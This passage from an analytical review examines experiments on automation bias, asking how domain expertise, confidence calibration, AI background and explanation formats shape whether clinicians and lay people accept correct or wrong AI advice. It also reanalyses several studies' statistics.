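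The bone X-ray experiment seems to be a clear case of knowledge protecting people from wrong AI advice. In 2021, a group of 54 radiography students and 40 qualified radiographers looked for injuries and other abnormalities in X-rays of hands, wrists and arms. Each participant read three examinations, drawn at random from 21. They gave an answer for each image, then saw a map of the areas that had most influenced the AI, and finally saw the AI's verdict with its confidence. The AI was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations.

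When the AI was right, accuracy rose by 13.0 points for students and 14.7 points for qualified radiographers. When it was wrong, accuracy fell by 9.6 points for students and 4.3 points for radiographers. These figures support the claim that novices lose most from wrong advice, but not that they gain most from correct advice. Students reported changing their diagnosis after seeing the AI's verdict in 33% of cases, compared with 19% for radiographers, a statistically significant difference.

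The difference between the groups' losses is much less reliable. The researchers calculated each group's accuracy on every examination and then averaged the results, so an examination with few answers counts as much as one with many. Pooling the published counts instead gives a loss of 6.4 percentage points for students (from 81 of 146 answers right to 26 of 53) and 4.1 points for radiographers (from 66 of 109 to 22 of 39). This shrinks the gap between the groups from 5.3 points to 2.3.

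The comparison between first and final answers is also flawed, because participants gave their first answers about single images but their final answers about a whole examination of two or more images. Some of the change may come from having seen all the images. Many participants also used a phone, which may partly explain why both groups' unaided accuracy was little better than chance.

#### Trainees and trained clinicians

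Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, report the most extreme difference. They asked 21 clinicians, 11 of whom had completed their medical training, to read children's medical records and decide whether to refer each child for an autism evaluation. Each clinician read two cases without AI and two with software that underlined possible signs of autism and suggested a diagnosis.

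| The AI's suggestion | Trainees' correct decisions | Trained clinicians' correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 11 of 16 (69%) | 9 of 16 (56%) |
| Wrong | 0 of 4 (0%) | 4 of 6 (67%) |

The trainees were right only when the AI was right, while the trained clinicians did slightly better when it was wrong. This interaction between training and the correctness of the suggestion was statistically significant (*p* = 0.031). Leroy and colleagues conclude that expertise reduces automation bias but can also lead clinicians to neglect valid advice.

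There are too few decisions to support this. The trained clinicians' lower accuracy with correct suggestions comes from two decisions out of 16. The trainees' 0% is based on four decisions, and an exact test comparing 0 out of 4 with 4 out of 6 gives a *p*-value of about 0.08. The analysis also appears to treat every decision as independent, although each clinician made two decisions with the AI.

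All ten decisions with a wrong suggestion were about two children. In one child's record, the researchers had forgotten to delete a sentence stating that the child had autism, while the software suggested that the child did not. With this suggestion, neither of the two trainees decided correctly, but two of the four trained clinicians did. Without the software, three of four trainees decided correctly, but neither of the two trained clinicians did. On this record, the trained clinicians did better than the trainees only when the software gave the wrong suggestion, which is hard to explain by better knowledge of autism and more likely due to chance.

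### When a doctor has no answer of their own

If knowledge protects people mainly by giving them an independent answer, experts should be easy to mislead about something new to them. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this on physicians, using an invented disease and treatment. An AI had supposedly labeled each of 60 patients as either highly or only slightly sensitive to the treatment. For each patient, the physician saw the label, chose whether to give the treatment and then learned whether the patient recovered.

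The labels had no bearing on recovery. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with or without treatment. At the end, the physicians rated the treatment's effectiveness for each type of patient from 0 to 100.

| | Labeled highly sensitive | Labeled slightly sensitive | Correct value |
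|---|---|---|---|
| **Effective treatment** | | | |
| Share of patients treated | 89% | 56% | |
| Rated effectiveness | 70 | 51 | 50 |
| **Useless treatment** | | | |
| Share of patients treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Rated effectiveness | 68 | 47 | 0 |

The physicians chose whom to treat based on the labels, and they still believed the labels after seeing 60 outcomes. In the first experiment, they denied an effective treatment to almost half of the patients with the less promising label. In the second, they came to believe that an ineffective treatment worked.

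Following the AI's advice left physicians with very little information to test it, because they could only tell whether a treatment worked by comparing treated patients with untreated ones. In the first experiment, the average physician left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, compared with 13 of the others.

The physicians may also have paid too little attention to untreated patients. In both experiments, their ratings for "highly sensitive" patients were close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered. They may have rated how often treatment was followed by recovery, without asking how many would have recovered anyway. Vinas and colleagues did not test this explanation directly.

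Earlier experiments by the same research group found similar errors among anonymous internet users. This suggests that general medical training, which includes some practice in weighing evidence, does little to help doctors who know nothing about the disease. But the doctors and the internet users took part in separate experiments, so the results don't establish that they were equally easy to mislead.

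Trusting the labels was also reasonable at first. Vinas and colleagues point out that doctors learn to follow established classification systems unless they have a strong reason not to, and nobody had told these physicians that the AI might be wrong. In practice, they would also have had the patient's history and their knowledge of similar diseases. The experiments therefore show how little protection physicians have against wrong advice when they lack domain knowledge, but do not test how well that knowledge would protect them.

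### Wrong diagnoses from a language model

Knowledge of AI might provide some of what domain knowledge doesn't. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, which Sánchez reviewed, reports a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All of them had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate a model's output critically.

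NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a study in which physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from GPT-4o alongside their usual reference sources. Half of them had access to the model's unaltered recommendations. For the other half, researchers deliberately added errors to the recommendations for three of the six cases. About 70% of participants in each group consulted the recommendations.

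Physicians with the unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with the flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the flawed recommendations lowered scores by an estimated 14 points, with a plausible range of 8 to 20. The physician's first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with the unaltered recommendations and 76.1% with the flawed ones.

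These averages include three cases in which the advice was the same for both groups. If both groups did equally well on those, the errors lowered first-choice accuracy on the other three by about 29 points, to a little over 60%, so the physicians probably still diagnosed most of the affected cases correctly. If the 30% who did not consult the model never saw the errors, they lowered accuracy by about 40 points among those who consulted it.

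The trial had no group without AI, so some of this damage may come from missing good advice rather than from being misled by flawed advice. Some physicians who got a case wrong with flawed advice might also have got it wrong alone. The results show that a medical degree and 20 hours of AI training together do not prevent over-reliance, but they don't show how much either one helps.

Other trials suggest that how often language models mislead doctors varies widely. Doctors lost about a third of their right answers to wrong advice in the dermatology trial by Chanda and colleagues, but almost none in the nephrology trial by Bentegeac and colleagues. Most of the nephrology participants were specialists in the subject, which may have helped. But the two trials used different models and kinds of question, and they may have used different criteria for when a doctor was misled.

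### Planted errors and real ones

Most of these experiments contain far more wrong advice than a doctor would see at work. Dratsch and colleagues made 30% of the suggestions in their main set wrong, a quarter of the advice in Gaube and colleagues' experiment was inaccurate, and one group in the language-model trial saw errors in half of its cases. Researchers do this because an experiment with 1% wrong advice would need thousands of cases to measure its effect.

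Mammography screening illustrates how rare some errors are in practice. Sánchez describes MASAI, a Swedish trial in which about 106,000 women had their mammograms read either by two radiologists or with AI support. In the AI group, readers detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, and another 1.6 per 1,000 came to light before the next screening. An AI that missed one in five of these cancers would therefore give false reassurance in fewer than two cases per 1,000. (False alarms are more common.)

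AI support in this trial raised the detection rate from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 without increasing the proportion of healthy women who received false alarms. Any over-reliance on the AI did not cancel out this benefit. But screening trials like this measure the combined result of radiologists and AI, and do not record whether radiologists caught the AI's individual errors.

Studies that plant many errors in the AI's advice exaggerate both the total harm from wrong advice and the advantage of experience. From Dratsch and colleagues' figures, overall accuracy works out to 62% for inexperienced readers and 71% for very experienced readers when 30% of suggestions are wrong. If only 5% were wrong and readers responded in the same way, accuracy would be 77% and 80%, and the gap would shrink from almost 10 points to less than 4.

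People who see many AI errors may become more watchful. In the bone X-ray experiment, where the AI was wrong on nine of 21 examinations, average trust in AI fell by 0.7 points on a 0-to-5 scale among both students and qualified radiographers. A radiologist who has seen hundreds of correct suggestions in a row may be easier to mislead than one who sees an error every few minutes. If so, laboratory experiments understate how often people accept a wrong suggestion in practice, even though they show people more wrong suggestions than they would normally see.

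#### Errors that experts would make too

Planted errors may also be easier to catch than real ones, because researchers can plant them in ordinary cases that an expert would get right alone. In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026) instead studied images of skin lesions that several AI models had all misclassified. They measured how well human diagnoses matched the correct labels using Cohen's kappa, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.61 for a comparison group of images and 0.08 for the images that the AI models got wrong.

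On images like these, *q* in the formula is low even for experts, so wrong advice can change few of their answers from right to wrong. They are also unlikely to catch the error. If researchers deliberately gave wrong advice on clear images, they would find a large advantage for experts, but that advantage might almost disappear when a real AI fails.

AI can also make mistakes on cases that people find easy. In the bone X-ray experiment, participants' first answers were right 62% of the time on examinations that the AI got wrong, compared with 49% on those it got right. This AI had done well on its original test images but badly on X-rays from a different hospital. Mistakes on easy cases can happen when images differ from the AI's training data. Knowledge is likely to protect people much better from these mistakes than from errors on images that are ambiguous to everyone.

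### How far knowledge protects

People with more domain knowledge usually do better when the AI is wrong, but wrong advice still misleads many of them. The most reliable evidence for both points is Gaube and colleagues' experiment, because of its size. The radiologists' advantage in that experiment was about the same with accurate and inaccurate advice, so much of what looks like resistance to wrong advice may just be the benefit of knowing the subject.

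It is less certain whether knowledge also lowers the misleading rate. The results for the very experienced mammogram readers and the Munich neuroradiologists suggest that it can, at least for radiologists judging false alarms, but the Barrett's experiment suggests that it may not. Although the neuroradiologists and the endoscopists had similar tasks, the conflict may not come from a difference between the specialties, because there were so few experts. There were five very experienced mammogram readers, three neuroradiologists and between four and six experts in Barrett's esophagus. A single unusually skeptical or trusting doctor could change any of these results.

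Suppose wrong advice misleads 30% of people in one group who first answered correctly, and 20% in the other. A study would need about 290 correct first answers followed by wrong advice in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. It would need more if each person gave several answers, since one person's answers tend to be similar. The Barrett's experiment had 52 such answers from non-experts and 18 from experts.

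## Confidence and knowing when one does not know

Knowing the right answer protects people from wrong advice only if they are confident enough to stick with their answer. People tend to be more open to advice when they feel unsure. For example, the quiz teams in Gor and colleagues' tournament missed chances to correct a wrong answer mainly when they were confident in it.

This habit works well if people feel sure mainly when they are right. The match between confidence and accuracy is called calibration. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026), a review of research on AI and self-assessment, gives the usual definition: a perfectly calibrated person who reports 70% confidence across many judgments is right about 70% of the time.

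### Equal knowledge, different calibration

Suppose Anna and Ben each answer 100 yes-or-no questions and get 70 right on their own. Each feels 90% sure of 50 answers and considers the other 50 guesses. An AI then gives them advice that is right 80% of the time, whether they feel sure or not. Both keep their own answer when they feel sure and use the AI's when they are guessing.

| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
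| Right without AI, on the 50 "sure" answers | 45 | 35 |
| Right without AI, on the 50 "guesses" | 25 | 35 |
| **Right without AI, in total** | **70** | **70** |
| Right with AI, on the 50 "guesses" | 40 | 40 |
| **Right with AI, in total** | **85** | **75** |
| Correction rate | 83% | 50% |
| Misleading rate | 36% | 50% |

Anna does better than the AI would alone, and Ben does worse. They know the same amount and follow the AI equally often, so Anna's advantage comes entirely from knowing which of her answers are guesses. She accepts correct advice more often than wrong advice because she follows the AI on the questions where she is most likely to be wrong, not because she has any special insight into its advice.

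Ben's average confidence of 70% matches his accuracy, so he is not overconfident on average, but he feels sure of the wrong answers. If he doubted every answer and copied the AI, his score would rise from 75 to 80. Doing the same would lower Anna's score by 5 points. Someone who felt sure of all 100 answers would ignore the AI and stay at 70.

As with the invented expert earlier, the AI helps less when its errors overlap with the user's. If it is right on all 50 questions that Anna feels sure about but on only 30 of the others, her score with its help is 75 instead of 85.

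Some experimental evidence suggests that calibration matters. Koch cites Ma and colleagues (2024), who found that people with better-calibrated confidence relied on AI more rationally and made better decisions with it.

### Wrong answers in place of "I don't know"

A calibrated person sometimes has to admit not knowing the answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested how AI advice that is nearly always wrong affects people's willingness to do so. In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the color of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could always decline to answer.

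The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online, so that the language model Step 3.5 Flash would make up an answer. In Study 1a, participants could ask the model each question. In Studies 1b, 2 and 3, those who asked for advice saw one of its recorded answers, and in Study 4 the recorded answers appeared automatically. Some participants in the last three studies earned 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and received nothing for "I don't know".

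| | "I don't know", without AI → with AI | Correct, without AI → with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1a | 36% → 6% | |
| Study 1b | 44% → 3% | |
| Study 2, no payment for accuracy | 17% → 1% | 28% → 10% |
| Study 2, payment for accuracy | 21% → 2% | 33% → 17% |
| Study 3, no payment for accuracy | 32% → 2% | 28% → 11% |
| Study 3, payment for accuracy | 41% → 8% | 27% → 16% |
| Study 4, no payment for accuracy | 35% → 1% | 27% → 7% |
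| Study 4, payment for accuracy | 39% → 7% | 27% → 14% |

Access to the AI almost eliminated "I don't know" answers in every study. The largest drop was in Study 1b, from 44% to 3%. In the groups not paid for accuracy, the share of correct answers fell from 27.5% to 9.2%.

In the unpaid half of Study 3, the AI raised wrong answers from 40% to 87% of all questions. Most of the extra errors replaced an "I don't know", but more than a third replaced answers that would have been right.

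Only Study 2 measured confidence. Without AI or payment, participants' average confidence was 30 on a 100-point scale and they answered 28% of questions correctly, so on average their confidence closely matched their accuracy. With AI, their confidence rose to 76 while their accuracy fell to 10%. Their added confidence probably came from the AI's confidently worded answers, which they had no means of checking.

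Paying participants for accuracy helped a little. With AI, they got 14% to 17% of questions right when paid, compared with 7% to 11% when unpaid. In Study 3, they also asked for advice on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3. But payment raised their use of "I don't know" by six percentage points at most. Under this payment scheme, answering is worthwhile only if one is more than 50% likely to be right. The percentages for Study 3 imply that paid participants lost about half a cent per question without AI and about six cents with it.

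These experiments show how wrong advice affects people who mostly lack the answer, not how typical AI use affects them, because the researchers deliberately chose questions that the model would get wrong. When they asked three stronger models the same questions, all three failed on the hardest question but often got the others right. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that participants' behavior cannot count as sensible delegation because the advice was so poor. But participants had no easy way to know the advice was poor, so giving the AI's answer instead of none may have been reasonable.

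The main analyses do not compare novices with experts either. People who know a film well should have more correct answers to lose and better reasons to keep them, so the effect on them could be quite different.

### Judging one's own work after using AI

Without AI, the people who perform worst on a test usually overestimate themselves most, a pattern known as the Dunning-Kruger effect. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) reports that in the original 1999 experiments, the bottom quarter of students placed themselves at the 62nd percentile on average, about 50 points too high. Kruger and Dunning argued that this happens because people need the same skills to recognize good work as to produce it.

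Part of the tendency for low scorers to overrate themselves and high scorers to underrate themselves may be a statistical artifact. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), which analyzes a skills survey of Canadian adults, avoids subtracting test scores from self-ratings because regression to the mean makes the difference depend on the test score. People with very low scores have often been unlucky as well as unskilled, so a realistic self-rating can look like overconfidence. Self-ratings unrelated to performance would also create the pattern. If everyone placed themselves at the 62nd percentile, people at the 12th would overrate themselves by 50 points and people at the 88th would underrate themselves by 26.

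In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) examined whether the pattern persists when people use AI. Participants used ChatGPT to solve logic problems from the US law school admission test and then judged how well they had done. According to Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, the researchers promised participants extra pay for accurate self-assessment.

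According to Koch's summary, the 246 participants in the first experiment scored about 3 points better than a comparison population but overestimated their scores by about 4 points. People overestimated themselves by similar amounts at every level of performance, so the Dunning-Kruger pattern disappeared. A second experiment with 452 people replicated this.

The weakest performers still overestimated their own work, and the stronger ones now did too. The flatter pattern may also arise partly because an AI brings people's scores closer together. A score achieved with AI is a poor measure of what someone knows, so the result does not establish that novices and experts in a subject are equally overconfident after using AI.

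Koch suggests that people judge their ability by the quality of their finished work, and that AI improves this work much faster than it improves their understanding. Koch expects this to affect domain experts less, because they have other evidence of how good they are. This is plausible, but the review cites no direct comparison of experts and novices that tests it.

Koch describes a randomized experiment by Li and colleagues (2025) in which people's confidence in their own judgments moved towards the confidence the AI expressed. The effect lasted after they stopped using the AI, and immediate feedback on their answers only partly reduced it. When people's confidence shifts to match the AI's, it is of little use for deciding when to overrule the AI.

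Self-confident people sometimes examine AI output instead of dismissing it. In a survey of 319 knowledge workers by Lee and colleagues (2025), also covered in the review, people who were more confident in their own abilities reported putting more effort into evaluating and steering what the AI produced. Those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking.

### A little knowledge of AI

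Whatever their domain knowledge, people can also misjudge AI because of what they know, or think they know, about the technology.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied knowledge of AI among 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. They then received a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers gave each participant one score for AI background, which combined a short quiz on AI, experience with AI and programming, and general familiarity with AI.

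People with the least AI background changed their answers after AI advice an estimated 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this pattern as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about AI overrate it and people who know more see its limits.

The curve is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on the 0-to-1 scale of AI background, so few had the strong background at which reliance seems to fall. The curve also counts every change of answer, including corrections, so a higher rate does not necessarily mean over-reliance. More useful evidence comes from people who did badly in the practice rounds. Among the answers they changed after AI advice, the share that went from wrong to right rose from about 50% to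 nearly 70% as their AI background increased. This suggests that knowledge of AI may help people tell correct advice from wrong advice when they are not good at the task.

A follow-up experiment found no such benefit. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. In the easier trials with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong AI recommendation 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the public. The cadets knew much more about AI, but after controlling for group, AI background did not predict who followed wrong advice.

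The cadets also got 77% of practice answers right, compared with 52% for the public, and took part three years later. Any of these differences, or their military training, could explain why wrong advice misled them less often.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. But the AI was right in only about half of the trials, so this would mean that people rejected about 90% of the correct advice. The count probably includes trials in which people's first answer was already right and they had nothing to change.

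### Actual and perceived expertise

People who know more about a subject usually also think they know more, which makes it hard to tell whether knowledge or confidence leads them to reject advice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence on this. In the study, 455 people made eight personal finance decisions, each with two equally good options and several worse ones. Participants chose an option, saw an AI's recommendation and could then change their choice. The researchers classed roughly 30% of participants as experts, those who rated their own financial skill highest.

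In the group that received advice on every decision, self-rated experts accepted it 38% of the time in the last two tasks, compared with 73% for everyone else. Many of these refusals did no harm, because when participants had already chosen one of the two best options, the AI recommended the other. But after the researchers adjusted for whether the first choice was good and how confident the person was in it, self-rated experts' odds of accepting advice were still about a third of other people's. Thinking of oneself as good with money therefore seems to matter separately from choosing well or feeling confident in a particular decision.

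Wolczynski and colleagues also compared self-ratings with measured accuracy, but as predictors of how people responded to an AI that sometimes declined to answer. Perceived expertise predicted their responses, while accuracy did not. But accuracy on a handful of decisions is a noisy measure of financial knowledge, which makes it less likely to predict responses even if knowledge affects them.

The aircraft experiment had a similar result. People who got all five practice answers right changed their answers after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for people who got none right. Horowitz and Kahn use the practice score as a measure of self-confidence, which is defensible because most of the variation in scores was luck. The average score was 2.65 with a standard deviation of 1.21, close to the 2.5 and 1.12 that pure guessing would have produced. Participants learned immediately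 whether each practice answer was right, so a lucky run may have given some of them unearned confidence. However, the researchers did not ask people how confident they felt, and some of the difference in how often people changed their answers could still reflect skill.

He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) measured the gap between perceived and actual ability more directly. In their study of 249 people, which Koch also reviews, those who overestimated their competence tended to reject AI advice they should have accepted. Regression to the mean complicates this result too, because people who overestimate themselves often have low scores, and so have more errors for the AI to correct.

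Self-ratings do not always predict how people use AI. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), students' ratings of their own AI skills and self-monitoring predicted neither how they managed their use of a language model nor how well they did on a science task. But these ratings were about AI and study habits, not knowledge of science.

Perceived expertise is probably a better predictor of who rejects advice than actual expertise, but there are few direct comparisons and the measures of actual expertise are crude. Perceived expertise would explain why the professional tutors in Chen and colleagues' experiment followed the AI less than people recruited online did, even though the tutors were no better at the task.

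## How explanations affect novices and experts

AI systems often show an explanation with their advice. Developers hope people will use the explanation to check the advice, accepting it when the reasons are good and rejecting it when they are not. If this worked, explanations would raise the correction rate and lower the misleading rate. But recognizing a bad reason takes some knowledge, and a person who lacks it may find the advice more convincing.

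Explanations take four common forms.

| Form | What the person sees | How the person could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence score | How sure the AI is, for example 87% | Compare earlier scores with how often the AI was right |
| Similar cases | Past cases with the label that the AI chose | Decide whether the cases are alike in the ways that matter |
| Heat map | Colors over the parts of an image that most influenced the AI | Look for something relevant in those parts |
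| Written reasons | A statement such as "the border is irregular" | See whether it is true and whether it supports the answer |

Some explanations are hard to check even for experts. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2023) point out in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* that a heat map shows which parts of an image influenced an AI but not why. A dermatologist who finds a suspicious feature in the colored area may assume that the AI used it, even if the AI was responding to a ruler or a pen mark on the skin. The review *Automated Skin Lesion and Cancer Detection Using Computer Vision* warns that some heat maps are also noisy and can change substantially after small changes to the image. Written reasons may have nothing to do with how the AI reached its answer, because a language model can write them afterwards to justify another system's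 output.

### What it takes to check an explanation

*Help Me Help the AI* (2022) reports what people who use AI to identify birds thought of several kinds of explanation. One participant liked explanations that list parts of the bird, because a user can agree or disagree with each part separately. Another objected that "very few bird species are differentiated based on their feet", which only someone who knows birds could point out. A beginner could confirm that the bird has the feet described and take this as support for the AI's answer.

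Suppose an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions, gets 80 right, and gives written reasons for every answer. A novice and an expert check the reasons for flaws. Each thinks they see a flaw in 4 of the 80 explanations for right answers. Among the 20 explanations for wrong answers, the novice sees a flaw in 2 and the expert in 12.

When the expert sees a flaw, the AI is right in only 4 of 16 cases, so the expert should overrule it. When the novice sees one, the AI is still right in 4 of 6 cases, so the novice does better to follow it. When the expert finds no flaw, the AI is right in 90% of cases, compared with its usual 80%. When the novice finds none, it is right in 81%, so a novice whose trust rises sharply after reading a plausible explanation is making a mistake.

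In *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, Ford and Keane (2022) tested how familiarity changes people's view of explanations. They showed 96 people an AI's correct and incorrect classifications of handwritten numerals, with similar examples as explanations. Some numerals were the familiar 0 to 9, and others came from Kannada, a script used in southern India. Familiarity strongly affected how long people took and how correct and helpful they found the system. The experiment examined how people understood the explanations, not whether they made better decisions with them.

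### Four explanations for skin disease

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed comparison of explanations for lay people and doctors. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. In one of its two experiments, 623 lay people decided whether moles were harmless or melanomas, a dangerous skin cancer. In the other, 153 primary care doctors named the disease shown in a photograph.

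The researchers randomly assigned participants to see the AI's answer with only a confidence score, or with a heat map, similar images or written reasons. They also varied whether participants answered before or after seeing the advice. Each participant judged 12 images, six of light skin and six of dark skin.

GPT-4V, a language model that can process images, wrote the explanations for diagnoses made by another AI. The researchers gave it the image and the diagnosis, right or wrong, and asked it to explain that diagnosis by listing only criteria it was certain of and saying nothing else. The explanations therefore supported the diagnosis even when it was wrong, and were unlikely to expose an error.

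#### Lay people judging moles

The lay participants first learned the usual warning signs of melanoma and practiced on two examples. The AI was then right on 10 of each person's 12 images. With its help, their average accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%. Accuracy rose by 11 percentage points on harmless moles but barely changed on melanomas.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Change when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong | Change over all images |
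|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence score only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points | +5.5 points |
| Similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points | +6.3 points |
| Written reasons | +13.4 points | −21.1 points | +7.7 points |

Written reasons produced both the largest gain and the largest loss. Neither differed statistically significantly from the result with the confidence score alone. But the gap between the effects of right and wrong advice was significantly wider with written reasons (*p* = 0.035), which is fairly good evidence that they made people follow the AI more.

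Losses exceeded gains partly because people had more right answers to lose than wrong ones to correct. If unaided accuracy was about 70% on every kind of image and in every group, the confidence score alone led people to correct about 28% of their wrong answers and give up 21% of their right ones. With written reasons, they corrected 44% and gave up 30%. Both rates rose by about half, so the reasons seem to have increased people's acceptance of the AI's advice more than their ability to tell good advice from bad.

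Accepting the AI's advice more often still improved accuracy overall, because the AI was right 83% of the time. If written reasons changed acceptance in the same way for other AIs, they would lead to higher accuracy than the confidence score alone whenever the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. With a less accurate AI, they would lead to lower accuracy than the score alone, and users can't easily tell which side of that threshold their AI is on.

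Participants were also bad at recognizing poor explanations. Three dermatologists had rated how correct each explanation was and how much it would help with the diagnosis. Among poorly rated explanations, written reasons for a right answer improved accuracy by roughly 10 points more than similar images or heat maps did, while the three forms did not differ clearly among highly rated ones. When the AI was wrong, written reasons also weakened the match between people's confidence and their accuracy.

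GPT-4V's explanations cited real but ambiguous features more often than invented ones, which were rare. In one case, the AI mistook an irregular but harmless mole for melanoma, and the explanation pointed out that its two halves did not match. A lay person could see that this was true and feel that they had checked the diagnosis. To catch the error, they would need to know that harmless moles can be asymmetrical too.

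#### Doctors naming a disease

The doctors had a much harder task. For each image, they typed as many as three possible diagnoses, without any information about the patient. Most of the images showed one of four diseases, and the rest showed other common skin conditions. The AI was right on about 79% of the images on average. Without the AI, the doctors' first choice was right only 11.5% of the time, and one of their choices was right 16.1% of the time. With the AI, first-choice accuracy rose by about 21 percentage points.

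After statistical adjustment, the doctors gained 18 points with written reasons, 21 or 22 with similar images or a heat map, and 26 with the confidence score alone, but these differences could easily be due to chance.

When the AI was wrong, the doctors' accuracy hardly changed, whatever kind of explanation it gave. Xu and colleagues conclude that the doctors' expertise made them resilient to the AI's errors. In Zewe's report *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, lead author Orson Xu explains that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against their training, while non-experts may form their opinion from the explanation itself.

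But the doctors had almost no right answers that wrong advice could change. If they were as accurate on the images that the AI got wrong as on the rest, all 153 of them together would have had about 44 right answers on those images. Accuracy also stays the same when a doctor switches from one wrong diagnosis to the AI's wrong diagnosis, so wrong advice could have influenced many doctors without affecting their scores. The lay people got about 70% of a two-choice task right, so wrong advice could lower their accuracy far more. The difference between the groups may therefore come mostly from the tasks.

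For a fairer comparison, the researchers gave 320 medical students the same task as the doctors. They classed participants as deferential if those participants got wrong every image that the AI got wrong. After statistical adjustment, the share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points lower among doctors than among students, and 7.3 points lower among people who knew more about skin disease than among those who knew less.

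This supports the idea that knowledge protects people, but the measure doesn't separate deference from low accuracy. Someone who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would still have a 78% chance of getting both of two such images wrong and being counted as deferential. If the students knew less, more of them would have been counted as deferential even if they followed the AI no more than the doctors did.

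The same problem affects another prominent finding, that people who did worst without AI deferred to it most. Among lay people, the deferential group was right 65.8% of the time without AI, compared with 72.5% for the others. These unaided scores appear to include the two images that the AI got wrong, and people who missed those images at first were more likely to end up in the deferential group. This overlap would create a gap of about 13 points even if everyone had equal ability and nobody changed an answer. The figures are therefore poor evidence that weaker people defer more, although they may well do so.

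The best sign that doctors used the written reasons critically is that the more confident doctors also tended to be more accurate. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.49 with written reasons, compared with 0.08 without AI. The reasons may have helped doctors judge when they were right. However, doctors with written reasons deferred more to the AI if they saw its answer first.

### Wrong reasons for identifying birds

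In the skin experiments, people usually saw good arguments for right answers and plausible arguments for wrong ones. Morrison and colleagues instead varied whether the explanation was correct. According to *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), they asked people to classify birds with AI support and gave some of them deliberately wrong or misleading explanations that did not fit the image. These explanations lowered accuracy, particularly for non-experts.

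This is more direct evidence that knowledge helps people deal with bad explanations, because experts and non-experts did the same task. Non-experts could in principle have seen the flaws, since the explanation did not match the picture, but they may have missed them because they were unsure what a term referred to or which features mattered. The result suggests that bad explanations harm experts less, but it does not establish that good explanations help experts catch an AI's wrong answers.

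Incorrect explanations may also affect people after they stop using the AI. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* describes a similar experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, in which participants identified architectural styles with help from written explanations. Incorrect explanations made them worse at the task, both with the AI and later when they worked alone. A novice who tries to learn from an incorrect explanation can learn the wrong thing, even when the AI's answer is right.

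### Two verdicts on a used car

An AI can also show how it judged different kinds of evidence. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, tested this with 240 people who had some experience of buying or evaluating used cars but were not professional dealers or appraisers. Each person judged whether the asking prices in 16 online listings were reasonable or too high. Three car experts had determined the right answers.

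The advice came from GPT-5.1, which judged each listing once from the photographs, once from the technical details and once from both. All participants saw this last verdict, which was right for 75% of listings. Depending on their group, they also saw the other two verdicts, a written explanation for each verdict shown, both of these or neither.

| Shown with the overall verdict | Followed correct advice | Rejected wrong advice | Right overall |
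|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 68% | 44% | 61.8% |
| Separate verdicts | 72% | 36% | 63.1% |
| Written explanation | 72% | 40% | 63.9% |
| Both | 77% | 35% | 66.9% |

People who saw the most information made the most correct decisions, but they also caught the fewest of the AI's errors. The discrimination measure *d′* rose only from about 0.31 with the overall verdict alone to 0.38 with the fullest display. Response bias shifted more, from −0.31 to −0.56, so participants with the fullest display were more inclined to agree with the AI. Participants gave no answer before seeing the AI's verdict, so these figures include cases where they would have agreed anyway. Someone who copied every verdict would have been right 75% of the time, more often than any of the four groups.

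The separate verdicts mattered only when they agreed. In those cases, seeing them raised acceptance of correct advice from 71% to 80% but reduced rejection of wrong advice from 38% to 25%. Participants treated agreement as confirmation, although the researchers had selected the listings so that the overall verdict was right equally often whether or not the separate verdicts agreed. Agreement might be informative in real use, but two verdicts from the same model are likely to share errors, so it would be weaker evidence than agreement between two independent opinions.

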